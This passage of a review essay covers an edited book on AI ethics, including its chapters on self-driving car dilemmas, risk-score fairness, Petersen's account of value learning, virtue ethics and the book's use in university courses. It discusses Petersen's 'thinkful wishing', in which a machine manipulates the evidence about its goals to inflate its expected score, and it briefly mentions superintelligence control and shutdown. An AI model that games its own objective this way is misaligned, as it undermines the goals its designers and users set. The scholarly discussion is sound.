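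Between 70% and 80% of Railton's students consistently approved of programming a car to swerve away from five people even if it killed one bystander. Approval for swerving into a wall and killing the car's own passenger rose from 35% to 65% over several years. Railton suggests that students had stopped imagining the car as a person and started thinking about general rules.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, argue that even the best moral rule does no good if people refuse to use machines that follow it. A car that minimises deaths might sometimes sacrifice its passengers, and people who approve of that rule may still not buy the car. If the rule puts buyers off, society loses the safety benefits. Bonnefon and colleagues take no side on whether designers should adapt to public opinion or try to change it, but designers need to know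 what it is in either case.

Asking people about such dilemmas might frighten them away from self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this worry with an online survey that 369 Americans completed. Half read three dilemmas before answering questions about their attitudes to the cars, and the other half answered the questions first. The main analysis, limited to the 264 people who had never heard of the dilemmas (132 in each group), found no significant difference in excitement, fear, expected safety or willingness to buy. The data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by factors of between 2.2 and 7.4. The factor was lowest for excitement, where the evidence is weak.

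The survey shows that talking about dilemmas probably does little damage. It does not test whether people would reject a car because of its ethics, and Bonnefon and colleagues rely on their earlier research for that. Regulators can also limit the choice. Many banned bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some cars, because the bars endangered pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Opting out is also harder for some people than for others. Defendants in American courts cannot personally refuse COMPAS, a program that rates their risk of reoffending, though voters can elect judges who promise not to use it. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had predicted reoffending for 38% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

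When groups reoffend at different rates, a useful but imperfect risk score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and have equal error rates. Suppose that 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend, whichever group they belong to. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have high scores, a program that flags everyone with a high score will wrongly flag 33% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, but only 14% of those in group B. People have to choose which kind of fairness matters more, because more data will not settle that question.

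### Petersen: how could a machine learn a final value?

Russell's machines learn what people want from how people behave, but they already have the goal of satisfying human preferences. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks how a machine could learn its most basic goals. An instrumental value is something an agent seeks as a means to something else, and a final value is something it seeks for its own sake. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because keeping it usually helps to win. It will give up the queen whenever that wins the game, so the queen's value is instrumental and winning is the final value.

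It is easy to see how AlphaZero learned the first value and hard to see how it could have learned the second. Petersen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning is more than arbitrary change. A blow to the head that happened to improve someone's goals would not count.
2. A learner therefore needs some standard by which to correct its mistakes.
3. If it corrects a supposedly final value by a further standard, meeting that standard was its real final value all along.

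So it seems that a machine can never learn a final value.

One way to respond is to make the machine unsure what its final value is. Petersen discusses a design that Bostrom adapted from work by Daniel Dewey. The machine considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. It might be 3% confident in U₁, 17% confident in U₂, and so on. It then scores each possible world *w* by the weighted average

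Û(*w*) = 0.03 U₁(*w*) + 0.17 U₂(*w*) + …

The machine updates the weights using a fixed "value criterion", such as doing what humans would find most rewarding. Bostrom concedes that the final goal never changes, only the machine's beliefs about it. Petersen is willing to call this learning, because he thinks an agent can learn a final value by making a vague one more specific. For example, when Scrooge turns from hoarding money to spreading cheer in *A Christmas Carol*, we could say that he gained a new final value, or that he discovered what his vague goal of happiness involved.

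#### Adjusting the goal to what is easy

A machine that can revise its goals may adopt whatever goals are easy to achieve, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, which is believing that the world is already as one wants it to be.

The weights in the formula depend on the machine's beliefs about the world, which its actions can change. Suppose a plan scores 4 out of 10 on one utility function and 8 on another, and the machine assigns each function a 50% chance of being right. The plan's expected score is then 6. If the machine can arrange for the evidence to favour the second function by 90% to 10%, the plan's expected score rises to 7.6, even though the plan achieves nothing more.

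#### Blending simple values

Petersen proposes giving the machine many simple final values, with rules about how they interact, so that together they point towards one complex value. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal".

He starts from a puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing might be after flies, food or just dark spots. It is more plausibly after flies if it also needs the right warmth, smell and sound, and moves elsewhere when the flies turn out to be metal balls. Similarly, a machine rewarded only for the sight of smiles might fill the world with tiny smiley faces. If it is also rewarded for laughter, people saying they are happy, an absence of coercion and certain brain scans, it may do best by working out that happiness usually lies behind all of them.

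Petersen illustrates the blending with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. In a simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. People agonise over such choices because they think some ways of weighing their aims are better than others. Petersen takes this as a sign that there is a further value, such as happiness, that they are trying to identify.

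Coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and goals fit together overall, guides the weighing. Petersen compares it to seating wedding guests so that as many as possible sit near people they like, a problem that is similarly hard to compute. He suggests choosing moral values by giving the machine simple aversions, for example to violence, and letting it look for principles that make the best sense of them. Philosophers often reason like this, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree.

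Petersen describes the proposal as the barest outline. He does not say which simple values to include or how to combine them, a gap he calls the "recipe problem". It is serious because the first failure with a superintelligence might also be the last. He also leaves open when a set of signals has a single phenomenon behind it. Happiness might be several things, or the machine might find some other state that satisfies all the signals at once.

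Petersen's comparison with evolution points to the same danger. Natural selection gave people many separate rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to reproduction, but people have learned to enjoy sex without having children. Coherence does not guarantee good values either. In the earlier *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. The result depends heavily on the values the designers put in at the start, so even the bottom-up approach requires them to choose some values from the top down.

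### Wallach and Vallor: preferences and virtue

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor doubt that machines can learn the right values by observing people. In a passage that Symons quotes, they write that watching behaviour may reveal preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". If most people in a town do not want neighbours of another religion, a machine could learn this preference perfectly without learning whether it should help keep such neighbours out.

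Massaguer Gómez reports that Wallach and Vallor want to combine value alignment with "virtue embodiment". A virtue such as honesty or compassion is a settled disposition to notice what matters in a situation and act well. It could help where no rule applies and where the people involved have bad preferences. Wallach and Vallor also mean "embodiment" literally, since they think a safe machine would need to perceive the physical world, and its own place in it, much as humans do. They do not expect this soon, and Kaufman notes that they expect AI to keep working in limited moral contexts for decades, with testing and human oversight.

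A defender of value alignment could answer that preferences are only part of the evidence. People also criticise their own preferences, argue about justice and regret what they have done, and a machine can observe all of this. Petersen's method of looking for principles that fit people's considered judgments is one way to use this evidence. Basing machine ethics on virtue raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which traits are virtues and which people are good examples of them. Symons adds that it is unclear how a machine-learning model could embody virtues.

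Wallach and Vallor could reply that a description of what people think can never be enough, because deciding which of their judgments deserve weight already takes moral judgment. That seems right, but the same objection applies to every approach in the book. The defender might also prefer a machine that defers to flawed people over one that acts on its own idea of virtue, because people can still correct the deferring machine if it is wrong.

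## Use in teaching and as a reference

Two reviewers disagree about whether the book suits beginners. Massaguer Gómez calls it an anthology of research papers and would recommend it to readers who want to go deeper, but not as an introduction. Symons thinks it will be "an approachable and fun text for courses" and a valuable resource for researchers.

Both have support in the book. Most chapters defend a proposal rather than survey the debate around it. Devlin's chapter, for example, mentions the basic problems with sex robots, but mainly as background to its argument for redesigning them. The chapters also rarely build on one another. Massaguer Gómez compares many of them to separate islands, citing Wolfram's chapter on a symbolic language for contracts as an example.

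Students can follow most chapters without reading the others, which is convenient for a teacher who wants to assign only one or two. Examples like Schwitzgebel and Garza's talking cow need no technical background. Liao's introduction, which both reviewers praise, can partly serve as a textbook. Symons expects Kamm's chapter to help readers navigate the literature on trolley problems, because it separates the original philosophical puzzle from the questions of liability, risk and design that carmakers face.

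The two verdicts are compatible, since a chapter can work well in a course even if the whole book is a poor place to start.

### Seven courses

Public reading lists from seven university courses include the book or chapters from it:

- Rutgers University, spring 2022: Goodlad and Guerrero (2022), in *The Ethics & Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, assigned the chapters by O'Neil and Gunn, Devlin, and James. Railton's was additional reading.
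- McGill University, autumn 2023: Maclure (2023), in *Problems of Philosophy*, required the chapters by Schwitzgebel and Garza, Russell, and Wallach and Vallor. Those by Liao and James were optional.
- Queens College, City University of New York, autumn 2023: the course plan in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* requires Petersen's chapter.
- Columbia University, autumn 2024: Vogt (2024), in *Philosophy of AI*, assigned Railton's chapter for the first week, with a paper by Raphaël Millière on the alignment problem.
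- Stanford University, spring 2026: Moore and Gottlieb (2026), in *How to make a moral agent*, required Railton's chapter for the second class and told students that Railton might visit.
- University of Minnesota Morris, undated: *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* includes Russell's chapter in a unit on superintelligence and existential risk.
- University of Edinburgh, 2020/21 and 2024/25: a postgraduate course had Liao's whole book on its general reading list. The 2024/25 list is only "representative", because the specific readings change every year.

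Seven courses are too few to show how widely teachers use the book. One of them also has a connection to it, since Shannon Vallor organised the Edinburgh course in 2020/21, according to the University of Edinburgh. The book was still on the list four years later under a different organiser.

None of the seven courses clearly assigned the whole book. Maclure came closest, telling students in the syllabus that many of the readings were in Liao's collection, but also that there was no textbook. The courses required only a few of the book's chapters, although the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad, in an endorsement, had "no doubt" that it would become required reading in courses on AI and ethics.

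Nine of the seventeen chapters appear on at least one of the six lists that name chapters. Railton's is on three lists, and Russell's and James's are on two each. The other eight chapters, including Kamm's, Asaro's, Schneider's, and the one by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, are on none. Sometimes the teachers chose another work by the same person. For example, the Rutgers students read parts of Schneider's book *Artificial You* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

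The Queens College course is the best evidence about beginners, because its designer expected students with no previous exposure to AI and perhaps little philosophy. The course scheduled Petersen's chapter for the eighth week, after classes on machine learning, existential risk and possible paths to superintelligence. This fits fairly well with Massaguer Gómez's advice that newcomers can read such a chapter but need some preparation.

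Some recent courses don't use the book. Exeter College Oxford's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summer course, has twelve required readings, nine of them from 2023 or later and none from Liao's collection. Its reading on alignment is about language models, which get little coverage in a book whose chapters mostly date from before 2020. For existential risk, the course uses *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne.

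### Missing topics

Symons's main complaint is that Part II, on the near future, has no chapter on privacy, bias, opacity or fairness. Liao's introduction covers several of these subjects. Symons also accepts that O'Neil and Gunn's contribution comes close to being such a chapter, although its main purpose is to offer a tool for data scientists and ethicists.

The syllabuses support the complaint. For a class on algorithmic bias, Goodlad and Guerrero paired O'Neil and Gunn's chapter with two papers by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, and they used books by Shoshana Zuboff and Jathan Sadowski for surveillance and privacy. Maclure took readings on moral status, alignment, virtue and work from Liao's book but needed other sources on explainability and privacy.

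Symons also thinks the book neglects technical solutions to ethical problems, such as differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise to data so that researchers can see patterns in a group without learning much about any one person. In a survey about drug use, for instance, each person could toss a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 40% say "yes", the researchers can estimate that 30% have used drugs, but they can't tell from any one person's answer whether that person has.

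This second criticism is fair about privacy but less fair about the rest of the book. The chapters by Loreggia and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues are technical, but most of the book's technical work is about alignment.

### Does the long term belong to science fiction?

Kaufman recommends concentrating on short- and medium-term solutions and leaving the long term to science fiction. Kaufman argues that current systems already do a lot of harm and that, given the limits of machine learning, the predictions behind Part III lack scientific evidence. Others held similar views at the time. In 2022 Goodlad and Guerrero put superintelligence under the heading "Later or Never" and told students that such problems were unlikely to arise in their lifetimes.

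As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The limits of machine learning in 2021 are therefore no longer a good reason to ignore the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon, though this progress does not prove that it is. Some of the questions in Part III, such as how to oversee a system that has information its overseer lacks, are already practical.

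Kaufman's point about present harms still stands, but it is a reason to work on those harms, not to neglect later ones. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Vincent Müller disagree about how worrying existential risk from AI is. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes chapters by both, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli say the two nevertheless agree that people can take both near-term and long-term risks seriously.

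### Use in research

Evidence of the book's influence on research is patchy. The document site UPDF AI lists 24 citations for the chapter by Schwitzgebel and Garza, but the count is undated and citation databases differ considerably. Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) cites a 2020 work by Kamm, presumably the chapter in Liao's book, as part of a dispute about whether trolley cases help in thinking about self-driving cars.

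*AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, lists the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn as one of six pieces of underlying research. The framework is the UK's periodic assessment of university research, and its case studies describe research that has had effects outside academia.

That is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. The case study rests mainly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had sold more than 250,000 copies, and on the policy work of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its text mentions each of the other five items in its list, but not the chapter. Oxford evidently thought well of the chapter as research, but the case study gives no example of a policy that the chapter changed.

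The chapter has also had some readers outside universities. The forum post *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises an earlier version. Its writer spent six to eight hours on the summary.

### Two other collections

A teacher who wants one book for a whole course has alternatives to Liao's. One is *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das, which also came out in 2020 and has 44 chapters. It is much broader than Liao's book, with chapters on accountability, transparency, race and gender, AI in East Asia and the Middle East, and AI in medicine, criminal law and migration.

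The *Handbook* therefore fills most of the gaps that Symons describes, although no chapter has privacy in its title. It is a poor substitute for Part III, because no chapter title mentions value alignment or superintelligence. The closest chapter, by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider, is about the singularity and whether people could merge with AI. Teachers can also use the *Handbook* one chapter at a time, as Linköping University did in 2024 with Judith Donath's chapter on relationships with artificial entities.

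*Contemporary Debates* has 29 chapters, and its editors want it to serve both university courses and research. It belongs to a series that pairs opposing views, so students often have two arguments to compare. For example, Anuj Puri argues that groups should have privacy rights of their own, while John Zerilli doubts that anyone has made an adequate case for this. But not every topic has opposing chapters. Both chapters on explainability are sceptical of it, and only one chapter covers the environment. The book covers privacy, fairness and explainability but has no chapter on autonomous weapons, which Asaro covers in Liao's book.

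Five of the book's chapters are about alignment and AI risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that people who disagree about alignment are often discussing different things. They may frame the problem in generic, mathematical or empirical terms, and may demand either perfect or merely adequate alignment, which makes six possible goals. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares people instructing a superintelligence to ants instructing people. The ants would lack the concepts to say what they needed. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, argues that no one can control a superintelligence without giving up either safety or capability.

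These chapters are mostly about what alignment means and whether it is possible. Liao's book has more on how to try to achieve it, including Russell's uncertain machines and Petersen's blended values. *Contemporary Debates* is probably the better main text for a general course, with a few of Liao's chapters added for alignment and moral status. The age of Liao's chapters is not a decisive objection because, as Nyholm and colleagues point out, questions about control, responsibility and alignment return with each new kind of AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the alignment problem in 1960.

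### Choosing chapters for a course

The six chapters in the table below would make a reasonable selection. Bostrom and his co-authors have put their own version of one chapter online, which helps students without library access.

Recent work can supply some of what the older chapters lack. Moore and Gottlieb's course includes *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) by Julia Haas and colleagues, which is about how to study the moral abilities of language models and would go well with Railton's chapter. Students who read both could ask whether a model that learned from text has the sensitivity that Railton wanted.

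Two chapters of *Contemporary Debates* also fit well. Arvind Narayanan argues that it may be a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair, and that people should examine the whole system of people and software around it. His argument is a useful test of O'Neil and Gunn's ethical matrix, since a designer could fill in the matrix carefully and still leave an unfair institution in place. Simon Chesterman argues that governments have done little to regulate AI because power has moved to private companies, most states fear driving innovation abroad, and global institutions work badly. His chapter shows students the obstacles to the greater international coordination that Bostrom and colleagues want.

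The other three companions are works by Neth, Thorstad, and Bradley and Saad that respond to the same problems as the chapters beside them.

| Chapter | What it still teaches | What students need first | Reading to set beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | How a machine might learn to notice what matters morally without a list of rules | A basic idea of how machines learn from data; the trolley problem | Haas and colleagues (2026) |
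| O'Neil and Gunn | How to work out whose interests an algorithm affects | The difference between a false positive and a false negative | Narayanan (2026) |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | How people with different politics could agree on which way policy should shift | Why competitors may cut back on safety even if they would all prefer not to | Chesterman (2026) |
| Russell | Why a machine that is unsure what people want may let them switch it off | Probability and expected value | Neth (2025) |
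| Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch | How a slightly wrong objective can lead to very harmful plans | How developers train systems with rewards | Thorstad (2026) |
| Schwitzgebel and Garza | How to design AI while its moral status is uncertain | The difference between utilitarian and rights-based theories; why behaviour may not prove consciousness | Bradley and Saad (2025) |
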